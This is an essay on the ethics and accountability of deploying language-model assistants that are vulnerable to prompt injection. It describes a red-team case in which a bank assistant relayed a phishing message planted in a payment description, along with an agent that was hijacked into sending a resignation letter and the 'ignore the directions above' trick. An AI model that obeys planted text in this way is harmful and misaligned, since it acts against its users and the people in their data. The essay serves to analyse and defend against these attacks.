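# The ethics of deploying language models that can be manipulated: prompt injection, accountability and the duties of organisations

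## What prompt injection is, and who is involved when it happens

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker writes text that makes the software follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the company that operates it or the person who uses it. The text can be an ordinary English sentence, without any code, and it can sit in an email, a web page, a shared document or the reference line of a bank payment until an assistant reads it. Nobody has found a complete fix, yet companies keep connecting assistants to inboxes, browsers and bank accounts. An organisation that does this exposes people to a risk it can know about but cannot fully remove, so the attack raises ethical questions as well as technical ones.

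### One stream of text

A language model predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, adds it, and repeats. Developers turn this into a product by writing the beginning of the text themselves. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison used a translation service as the simplest example. The developer writes an instruction to translate the following text into French, the program adds the customer's text, and the model continues the combined text with a translation. Riley Goodside, whose experiments prompted Willison's post, typed a sentence telling the model to ignore the directions above and produce a joke phrase, and the model produced it. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but the attack still worked.

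Today's assistants work on longer texts from more sources. When someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into a single sequence for the model. To keep the parts distinct, developers wrap each one in markers that give it a role, such as system, user or tool output. Providers train their models to give these roles different authority. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output, which includes retrieved emails and web pages, as information and never follow instructions in it. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and although training can make a model likely to respect them, it can't guarantee that the model will.

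The role a model internally assigns to a passage can depend mostly on the passage's style and hardly at all on its role markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity as it processed identical web text under different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every marker and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in markers for user text.

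That detailed demonstration concerns one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when the model confused roles more. Across 1,000 attempts to leak data through an agent (a system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending email), the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. On this account, a command on a web page can work because it sounds like something a user would write.

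### Injection by the user, injection by a stranger, and jailbreaks

Goodside's trick is a direct injection, in which the attacker types the text into the application. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users were doing the same to a recruitment start-up's bot that replied to posts about remote work, and one of them got it to threaten to overthrow the president. This embarrassed the start-up, but most of the people interacting with the bot were the ones manipulating it.

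Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind of attack, the attacker has no access to the victim's assistant and plants instructions in material the assistant is likely to read. They argued that when an assistant retrieves documents, having it read a stranger's text is comparable to running that stranger's code. In one of their tests, text invisible to human visitors on a web page steered Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also described attacks through emails, images, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into a chat. The harms they foresaw included stolen data, fraud, falsified summaries, and messages that spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm.

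Indirect prompt injection changes the moral situation a good deal because the attacker and the user are different people, and the user may only have asked for a summary.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user tries to make a model break its own rules, for example by coaxing it into giving instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the two terms interchangeably, and counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Usage remains loose. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance last updated in March 2026, describes prompt injection largely as users trying to reach data or functions they have no right to, and treats injection through planted text as a variant. Blue41, a security firm, classes jailbreaking as a goal and injection as a method. The two can overlap, since an attacker may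 plant text to switch off a model's safety rules. Blame depends most on who wrote the text and whether the user knew it was there.

Some neighbouring security risks raise the same questions of responsibility:

- Data can leak from an application without any attacker, when it shows one person information it holds about another.
- A compromised supplier can pass a weakness down to every application that relies on its software or model. Even an honest update can do damage, because safeguards that worked with one version of a model may not carry over to the next.
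- Poisoned training data plants the trouble before deployment. A model may learn a hidden response that a particular keyword later sets off.
- An agent with excessive permissions can do more than its task requires, so that any successful manipulation of it does more harm.

### A payment of two cents

bunq, a digital bank based in Amsterdam with about 20 million users, has offered them an AI assistant called Finn since December 2023. Finn had answered millions of queries in its first two years, according to bunq (2025). In April 2026 two members of Blue41, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, described what they had found when they tested the bank's assistant.

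In their attack, they first sent the target account €0.02, with a carefully worded instruction in the transaction's description field. Then they opened the app as the customer would and asked a routine question such as "Show me my recent transactions". To answer it, the application fetched the records, including the new payment, and passed them to the model, which followed the instruction in the description. The customer would have seen a request to confirm their identity again, apparently from the bank, inside the bank's own app. This was a phishing message, meant to trick a person into giving something away, and it could mention the customer's real transactions.

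Bunq's filters caught a crude injection with high confidence, but the testers' version resembled ordinary payment data and looked dangerous only after the model had acted on it. After the test, the two companies discussed changes such as restricting links and withholding unneeded transaction fields from the model. They confirmed together that the measures bunq adopted had fixed the vulnerability.

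This was a controlled demonstration, and nobody attacked a customer. The public account comes from Blue41, the firm that found the flaw, which also sells a monitoring service. A later version of its case study, which refers to the bank only as "a leading European bank", ends by offering that service to other financial institutions. Blue41 doesn't say exactly in either version which repairs the bank made, so outsiders have to trust that they work.

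Readers of the technology forum Hacker News discussed the case in June, after tvissers (2026) posted *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* there (Blue41's own material gives the sum as one cent in some places and two in others). One reader thought the danger overstated, since a victim would have to receive an odd payment, ask about it, and then click a link. tvissers replied that the customer need not ask about that payment, because any normal question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions will bring the text in. Another reader doubted that a payment reference could hold such a long message. A third had counted 132 characters against a limit of 140, and had sent the same words between two of their own accounts without trouble. These comments don't replace an independent test of the assistant, but each step of the route Blue41 described is plausible. The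 route depends on the fact that anyone who knows an account number can write a few words into its owner's records, as banking ordinarily allows.

### The parties

The attacker is whoever writes the planted text. Here Blue41's testers played that role, acting as a stranger who could spend two cents. The user is the customer who asks the question. bunq is the deployer, the organisation that uses the application with its staff, customers or the public.

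bunq is also the integrator, the organisation that builds the application around the model. In other cases these roles fall to separate companies, as when a shop buys a finished chatbot and puts it on its website. The integrator makes the choice on which an attack like this one turns, because someone has to decide that the model will read a field in which any stranger can write. It isn't an obviously foolish choice. Some of the Hacker News readers suggested showing payment descriptions to the customer without ever passing them through the model. Others pointed out that a request to list one's grocery shopping can't be met that way, and requests like that are much of the reason for having an assistant in the first place.

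The provider builds and supplies the underlying model, and in this case it is hard to identify. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* presents Claude as the model behind the assistant, but also mentions that bunq has an in-house router for managing different models and providers. AWS's *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock* shows that a cloud service is also involved. Blue41 does not identify the model it tested. A customer who wanted to complain to the provider would therefore not know which company to contact, even though the case is small and fairly well described.

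The last party is the affected third party, someone who does not use the system but can be harmed through it. The demonstration had no affected third party, but a real transaction history includes payments involving many other people, such as a landlord, a therapist or a friend repaying a loan. If the planted text had made an assistant send that history to a stranger, they would all have lost some privacy without ever having opened the app.

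In March 2026, a month before the case study appeared, bunq published a survey titled *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026). Because the company was reporting good news about its own product, the survey is weak evidence of how much users trust the assistant. It is better evidence that bunq invites them to trust it, and an attacker who delivers a phishing message through the assistant benefits from that invitation.

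### The "inherently confusable deputy"

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May, and a Twitter user had already come up with much the same name. SQL is the language programs use to give databases commands. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL where a name should go and make the database delete its records. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as part of the command. No one has yet found a comparable fix for prompt injection, although the name suggests there is one.

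Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to having "no idea how to reliably beat" the attack. By April 2023, Willison thought the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models were designed at the time. In the Hacker News discussion of the bunq case, Willison called the name a mistake because it suggests a remedy, which nearly four years of trying had not produced.

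The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, gives the fullest account of how prompt injection differs from SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so detecting suspicious text, training models to favour genuine instructions and marking data as data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. These measures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

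David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy. In computer security, this means a component that has privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. bunq's assistant could read a customer's records and address the customer in the bank's name, and the sender of two cents used it to do both, though they could do neither directly. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that manipulation will sometimes succeed, ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, and give a model no more privileges than the source of the text it is processing.

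The flaw may not be permanent. David C's claim is about current models, and researchers are trying to change them. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data tokens. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, so rotating them gives a word a different internal form in data than in an instruction. Models altered this way were better at separating instructions from data, even without dedicated safety training.

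Separation might not be enough. One participant in the thread that tvissers started imagined a restaurant listing which says the dining room is a pleasant 21 degrees if the assistant leaks company secrets to a certain address, and 13 degrees if it doesn't. This is a false statement of fact and contains no command, but an assistant looking for a warm restaurant might still act on it. An assistant is useful because what it reads affects what it does, so a better architecture could remove many attacks and still leave room for deception. Deployers also have to work with the models that exist.

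OpenAI makes a similar forecast using a different comparison. *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit, applied to conversational AI. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering, and less like a simple order to ignore previous instructions. In December 2025, Fortune quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

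The technology site The Decoder called that comparison misleading. The comparison seems fair as a description of the attacker's method, since the bunq payload passed the filters by looking ordinary. It is less useful for assigning blame, because a person who falls for a phishing email has at least seen the suspicious email, while bunq's customer would have seen only a message from their own bank, answering their own question.

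If the assistant had sent that message to a real customer, and the customer had lost their savings, the stranger who planted the text would clearly have done wrong. But such people are often impossible to find, and the assistant they manipulated is a piece of software. Is the model's provider also responsible for the harm, or the bank that built and deployed the assistant, or nobody else? There is also the earlier question of when an organisation may deploy such a system at all. David C acknowledges that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, but that leaves open how much risk is tolerable, and to whom. If an organisation may deploy the system, what does it owe its users, and the people who appear in its data without having chosen to? The British guidance in *AI Insights* calls a failure to protect users adequately "a breach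 of duty", but does not settle what protection is adequate when complete protection is impossible.

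## Who is responsible when an outsider misdirects the system

Suppose a thief had sent the two-cent payment, and the customer had typed their login details into the message that followed and lost their savings. Before blaming anyone for this, philosophers usually ask whether the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. The test goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance excuse people. Matthias gives a modern version in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper behind much of the later debate about AI. In this version, a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding the action, can freely decide to act, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

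### Knowledge and control in the bank case

The thief meets both conditions. They couldn't be sure the model would follow their instructions, but that doesn't make them less responsible, just as a burglar who tries a door is no less guilty for not knowing whether it is locked.

The customer meets neither condition. They asked about their recent payments, and nothing on the screen showed that a stranger had written part of the answer. They did control whether to type in their details, but the usual advice for avoiding phishing is to ignore the link and open the bank's own app, which this customer was already using. The other people in the transaction history had even less control over what happened.

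The bank is a harder case. Nobody there knew that this payment would arrive or that its wording would work, and nobody could make the model ignore it. If the two conditions apply only at the moment of the attack, the bank is not responsible. Philosophers often answer such excuses by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the bend, but could have decided not to drive. The bank's staff decided which fields the model would read, whether its answers could contain links, and which tools it could use. To decide well, they needed only the general knowledge that strangers write payment references and that models sometimes follow instructions in text they should only process.

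The provider controlled the model's training and understood the weakness better than most of its customers did. But it didn't decide to give the model payment references, and it can't control which fields someone else's application passes to the model.

Matthias describes an older rule for dividing responsibility between makers and operators. Whoever lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in the ordinary way, but the maker is responsible if it explodes, because candles aren't supposed to explode. The operating manual, written or understood, sets the boundary between the maker's responsibility and the operator's. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for what it does.

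Once a provider tells its customers that planted text will sometimes steer the model, hijacking becomes part of the product's described behaviour, and the rule makes the deployer responsible. Without that warning, a hijacked assistant looks more like an exploding candle. The rule doesn't fit perfectly, because for Matthias a manual transfers control by describing exactly what the machine will do. The bank learns from a warning about prompt injection only that it can't be sure what the model will do. The warning gives the bank no more control over the model, although the bank still controls everything it connects to the model.

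### Whether the attacker's crime excuses everyone else

The bank might reply that a criminal did this. That reply rests on a respectable argument about intervening agency, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out at length in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When one person creates a situation and a second person freely and deliberately exploits it to do harm, both the law and ordinary speech tend to treat the harm as the second person's doing. If a burglar uses a ladder left in someone's garden to break into the house next door, the ladder's owner hasn't committed the burglary. On this view, wrongdoers are responsible for their own actions, and without some such limit on other people's responsibility, every shop that sells kitchen knives would have to answer for stabbings.

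The principle shows that the bank isn't a thief, but the bank may still have done something wrong itself, and blaming the thief doesn't excuse it. Hart and Honoré also recognised that the principle doesn't apply when the first person had a duty to guard against exactly this kind of intervention.

Suppose a landlord knows that the lock on the street door is broken but doesn't fix it, and a burglar walks in. The burglar's free choice is no defence for the landlord, because the lock was meant to prevent burglary. English judges reasoned this way in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), about a decorator who left a client's house unlocked while fetching wallpaper.

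A bank that deploys a language model assistant is in much the same position as a landlord whose building has a broken lock. The landlord has a duty to mend the lock, which a passer-by who notices it does not, because the landlord controls the door, can foresee burglars, and has tenants who can't replace the lock themselves. Similarly, the bank's customers can't choose what the model reads, bank accounts attract thieves, and the bank has encouraged people to trust what the assistant tells them.

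Comparing the bank to a landlord is too harsh on the bank in one way, because a landlord can fit a sound lock and nobody can yet secure a language model as reliably. The bank can't make manipulation impossible, so its duty is only to make it rarer and less harmful.

The comparison with burglary also understates the bank's responsibility, because this thief, unlike a burglar, used the bank's assistant as a confused deputy. A closer parallel would be a doorman who gives the keys to anyone with a plausible story. An employer who knows the doorman does this bears some responsibility for the theft.

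The argument from intervening agency helps the provider more, because the integrator's choice also comes between the provider and the harm. If the provider gave a plain warning and the integrator went ahead, the provider can fairly say that the integrator made an informed decision. This defence is weaker if the warning was vague, or if the provider promoted the model for the use that went wrong. A provider that advertises its model's work inside a bank, as Anthropic has done with bunq's assistant, can't claim that it didn't foresee a bank using it.

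### What companies have admitted, and what deployers can no longer say

A deployer's responsibility depends largely on what it could have foreseen. When bunq launched its assistant in December 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already described indirect prompt injection, but a bank could perhaps have missed a research paper. Since then, the companies that sell language models have described the problem on their own websites.

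Microsoft (2025) warned in July that an attacker could use indirect prompt injection to extract a user's data or perform unintended actions with the user's credentials. It advises organisations to assume that such attacks will happen and to design systems "with the expectation that some attacks will succeed". When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". New safeguards had cut the success rate of its own test attacks on its browser agent to 1.4%, but the company wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls indirect injection the main new threat to every browser that acts for its user.

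OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration on the company's own browser agent. A model that OpenAI had trained to invent attacks placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledged that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

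These admissions also protect the vendors, since a customer who has been warned has less to complain about later. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the company, which sells an agent platform, as saying in December 2026 that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". The company's other claim, that banks stay accountable, is convenient for a vendor. But people with less to sell agree about the flaw. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June.

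A deployer that says "we didn't know" might mean that it didn't know language models are open to this kind of manipulation. After these statements, a bank or any other large organisation can't credibly say that. It might instead mean that it didn't know its own application was exposed, for instance because nobody had noticed that payment references reached the model. Only the deployer and its integrator can find that out, so their ignorance excuses them only if they looked properly. Or it might mean that it couldn't have predicted this particular wording. That is usually true, but the deployer's duty to guard against this kind of attack doesn't depend on predicting the wording.

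A small shop that bought a finished chatbot from an integrator has a better excuse than a bank for not knowing about the flaw, because it may never have read the provider's security pages. If the integrator knew about the flaw and kept quiet, much of the blame moves to the integrator. Larger firms can also misunderstand who is responsible. The newsletter secureagentics describes a chief executive who assumed the company could hold the model's provider liable if the model went rogue. This is a single anecdote from a writer who thinks providers push too much risk onto customers, but it shows that someone can know about the flaw and still be wrong about who bears the consequences.

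Admissions can also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that a newer Anthropic model resisted the attacks in all 129 browser test scenarios, but only with two safeguards that Anthropic builds into some of its own products. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. A bank that builds its own application around the model can't assume it will get the better result. If providers could one day truthfully promise such protection to everyone, a deployer that relied on the promise would have an excuse that deployers lack today.

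The admissions also bind the companies that make them. OpenAI is provider, integrator and deployer of its Atlas browser, so it cannot pass the decision to another business, though it can pass some of the burden to users. The post with the resignation letter ends by advising users to stay logged out of sites where they can, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The advice is sensible. But The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams because, it argued, the comparison shifts onto users a problem that OpenAI should fix. That objection is fair where the advice replaces protection that only the company can provide.

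### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Matthias thought that learning machines would produce harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A machine that keeps learning in use also picks up behaviour from its surroundings, and often works too fast or too far away for anyone to supervise. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. The lift's maker couldn't have predicted or prevented this, so blaming the maker would be unjust. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, and so had to face this gap in responsibility.

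Part of this argument fits language models well, because nobody can inspect one and list the sentences that will mislead it. Matthias also wrote that the programmer hands part of the control over the product "to the environment", which nearly describes prompt injection. But here the environment includes a person who wants that control and uses it on purpose. That person meets both of the classical conditions for responsibility. If the police never find the attacker, the victim has nobody to confront, but the problem is finding the person responsible, as in any unsolved burglary.

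The argument is weaker when it comes to the deployer. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but sets this aside as "a different point", though it is the main point when the flaw is publicly documented. Matthias also argues, in another footnote, that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't help to settle responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. But people are often held responsible for risks they know only statistically. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the risk without being able to predict which child will step out. Similarly, a bank that knows its assistant will occasionally follow a stranger's instructions knows enough to decide whether the assistant should be able to move money.

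A narrower gap in responsibility remains. If a bank takes every precaution that anyone could reasonably ask and an unusually clever attack still gets through, the thief is to blame, and perhaps no one else is.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller find such results tolerable, in an argument comparing AI with bridges that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took proper care, and people accept this as long as engineers have made failures as rare as is technically feasible and minimised the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that the dispute is about whether anyone can set a reasonable standard of care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Prompt injection makes the comparison harder because attackers, unlike the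 wind, can study a system's defences and adapt to them.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and denies that there is a gap at all. He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can accommodate new technology, not a status that vanishes when one condition fails. This is partly persuasive in the bank's case. Even if nobody there deserves blame, a customer can still demand an explanation and expect the bank to fix its system. But the flexibility also lets an organisation offer whichever kind of responsibility is easiest for it, such as an apology, so it matters which kind the customer is owed.

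### Many contributors, and the person nearest the accident

When many people contribute to a harm, it can also seem that nobody is responsible for it. Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Thompson rejected both holding the person at the top solely responsible and blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that each individual remains responsible if they meet the classical conditions, which are that they helped to cause the result and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

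Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She also worried about the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, because if all software has bugs, nobody seems to be at fault for any particular one. Prompt injection is easy to excuse in the same way, since even the companies that build the models say they can't promise to eliminate it. But even if the model is flawed, someone still decides whether an assistant will read strangers' text and display links.

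In the bank case, each contribution looks innocent on its own. Payment references were harmless for decades, a model that follows written instructions is useful, and customers like a bank that answers questions. The danger came from combining them. One team may have chosen the model, another supplied the transaction data and a third bought the filter, with nobody responsible for the combination. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, a paper mainly about the prompts users write, conclude that responsibility for what models produce is distributed across users, developers, institutions and societies. That is probably right, but unless someone specifies each party's duties, each can blame the others.

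Sometimes the wrong person is blamed when an automated system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the instruments and automation had shaped what the operators could see and do.

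An agent that asks for permission could put its user in that position. OpenAI designs its browser agent to seek confirmation before some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. If a hijacked agent asks and a busy user approves, the record will show that the user authorised the action. Experiments offer some evidence of how often people catch such requests. A confirmation step gives someone real control only if they can see what is wrong and have a fair chance to stop it. The same thing could happen to the bank's junior engineer, who added payment references to the model's input because managers wanted an assistant that could answer questions about grocery bills.

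### Blame, explanation, compensation and prevention

Some of the disagreement about responsibility gaps arises because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, building on the legal philosopher Hart's distinctions, separate culpability, or deserved blame, from moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. They add public accountability, the duty of officials to justify themselves before a public forum, and active responsibility, which concerns preventing future harm and promoting shared goals. They treat compensation largely as something that blame helps to bring about, but it is better treated separately here because a person can owe money for a harm without having done anything wrong.

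Suppose the bank had taken reasonable precautions before the customer lost their savings, but the thief used a new method and the police never found the thief.

The thief is to blame, but the duty to explain falls mostly on the bank, because only the bank can reconstruct which payment reached the model and what the customer then saw. The provider may have to help, since it alone may be able to study the model closely. Neither can say exactly why the model obeyed the thief's instruction, so the opacity that worried Matthias does leave a gap in the explanation. But the bank can explain why the payment reference was in the model's input, who approved this, and what tests came first. People made these decisions for reasons, and the customer is entitled to hear them. If a tax office ran the assistant, it would owe the explanation to the public as well.

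The thief ought to return the money but won't, so either the customer or the bank must bear the loss. The customer could lose everything, while the bank chose to run the risk, gained from the assistant, and can spread the loss over millions of accounts. It is therefore fairer for the bank to pay, even though it did nothing blameworthy. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a related argument from economics for placing the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, which often won't be the user. They apply it to providers, who might object that they can't foresee every use of their product. Neither argument establishes what courts would order.

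Responsibility for prevention is shared most widely. The bank has to restrict what the model can read and do, and the provider has to keep improving the model and be honest about its limits. Other banks that read about the attack also acquire a duty to check their own assistants, although they have done nothing wrong and owe this customer nothing.

If the bank had skipped testing after its supplier warned it, it would share the blame with the thief. If the provider had assured the bank that payment references were safe to process, some of the bank's share would move to the provider. In either case, the bank would still have the duty to explain.

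Prompt injection gives some support to the idea of a gap in active responsibility, but little to the idea that nobody can be responsible because nobody could have known. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term for cases where people don't see that preventing a harm is their job, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to act. A chief executive who expects the provider to answer for everything doesn't see that preventing harm is also their own job. A security engineer who knows about the flaw but can't delay a launch may see it but lack the ability to act. For that engineer, preventing the harm may mean persuading the company not to launch the assistant.

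## Whether it is permissible to deploy a system with a flaw that cannot be fully fixed

Whether that engineer should try to stop the launch depends on whether launching would be wrong. The flaw alone doesn't make it wrong, because almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate a person's rights. If any probability did, driving through a town would violate the rights of the people who live there. But if small probabilities never counted, a company would be free to endanger millions of people as long as the risk to each was small.

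In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson discusses Nozick's question and suggests that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others expose them to risk. Such a right stands unless something overrides it, but it is hard to say what does. It might be enough that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, or that the company could justify the risk to each exposed person individually. Or perhaps those people have to agree to it. The same assistant could pass one of these tests and fail another.

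### Weighing expected harm against expected benefit

The best-known version of the expected-benefit test comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. The man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the evening before. Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L.

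Hand didn't blame the barge's owner for its breaking loose, because the men who handled its ropes would have ignored any protest from the bargee. He faulted the owner because nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The case fits prompt injection well, since a deployer that can't prevent every hijacking can still limit the damage from one.

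Suppose a bank's assistant has a 2% chance each year of a hijacking that causes £2 million of losses (the figures are invented). The expected loss is £40,000 a year. A precaution that halves the chance saves £20,000 a year on average, so the bank owes it to people if it costs £15,000 a year, but not if it costs £30,000. A second precaution that halves the remaining chance would save only £10,000 a year.

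The same arithmetic applies to the launch itself if we treat "don't launch" as a precaution whose cost is the benefit that everyone forgoes. With the £15,000 precaution in place, the remaining expected loss is £20,000, so the launch passes if the assistant's annual benefit exceeds that of the best alternative by more than £35,000. The £2 million has to include what customers and third parties would lose. If a bank counts only the refunds it expects to pay, the launch will pass more easily.

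The 2% estimate is the weak point in this calculation. Hansson remarks that probabilities are fully known only in textbook cases such as fair dice, and that estimates for a new type of component need continual updating. Here the probability also depends on whether criminals try, which depends on what they could steal. If the true figure were 4%, the £30,000 precaution would save £40,000 and the bank would be obliged to take it. An organisation that wants to avoid the expense can probably find a respectable estimate that justifies doing so. It has much more control over L, because it decides which records the assistant can read and whether it can move money. The organisation therefore has good reason to work on limiting the worst case before arguing about how likely it is.

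Hand's formula also needs a monetary value for L, which is hard to set when the loss isn't financial. In *Negligence*, Simons uses a version of the Ford Pinto story, labelled as mythical, in which a manufacturer could prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries by strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million cars for $11 each. The repair would cost $137.5 million, and whether the formula requires it depends on the monetary value assigned to a death. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) objects to the whole exercise, arguing that injury to a person isn't "just another cost" with an optimal level.

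Even someone willing to put a monetary value on every harm might worry about how the risks are distributed. Hansson compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a strict comparison of expected harm favours concentrating the risk on one person, which many people would think unfair.

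### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism is a moral theory based on that worry. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them as individuals, so they can't pool their complaints. For example, millions of viewers who would miss a televised match can't combine their disappointment to outweigh the suffering of one person who will keep getting electric shocks until the broadcast stops.

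Suppose the invented bank has 200,000 customers, and the £2 million loss would fall on 40 people, at £50,000 each. The £30,000 precaution, which Hand's formula didn't require, would cost each customer 15p a year.

If the 40 victims could be any of the customers, each customer's expected loss is 20p a year. The precaution would save each of them 10p and cost them 15p, so nobody has much reason to want it in advance. But suppose the 40 are always the same people, who don't use the assistant but whose details it can reach. Each of them faces a 2% yearly chance of losing £50,000, an expected loss of £1,000. The precaution would save each of them £500 and still cost no customer more than 15p. Hand's formula gives the same answer in both cases because the totals are the same. A contractualist can say that the 40 have a strong complaint if the precaution isn't taken, while the customers would have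 hardly any complaint about paying for it.

When everyone shares the risk equally, as in the version with random victims, contractualists disagree. Those who take the *ex ante* view judge a principle by each person's prospects beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism notes that this makes the theory hard to tell apart from utilitarianism in practice, and the 10p and 15p are an example. On the *ex post* view, which Scanlon held in 1998 and later moved away from, whoever ends up losing £50,000 can reasonably ask why 15p was too much, and that complaint is what counts, even if nobody yet knows who will make it.

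The ex post view seems to forbid far too much. Somebody will die in a traffic accident through no one's fault, and no driver's convenience matters as much as a life, so the view would seem to rule out driving. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can avoid choosing between banning ordinary activities and adding up harms and benefits as non-contractualists do.

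Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends a narrower version of the ex post view that excludes remote risks. A future victim's full complaint counts only when harm is foreseeable, meaning that the chance of at least one victim is close to one. Even then, a promise to compensate the victim properly can remove the complaint. How quickly small chances add up therefore matters a good deal to contractualists as well as to security engineers.

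### How small chances add up

If each attempt to hijack an assistant succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% over 100 attempts and about 99% over 1,000.

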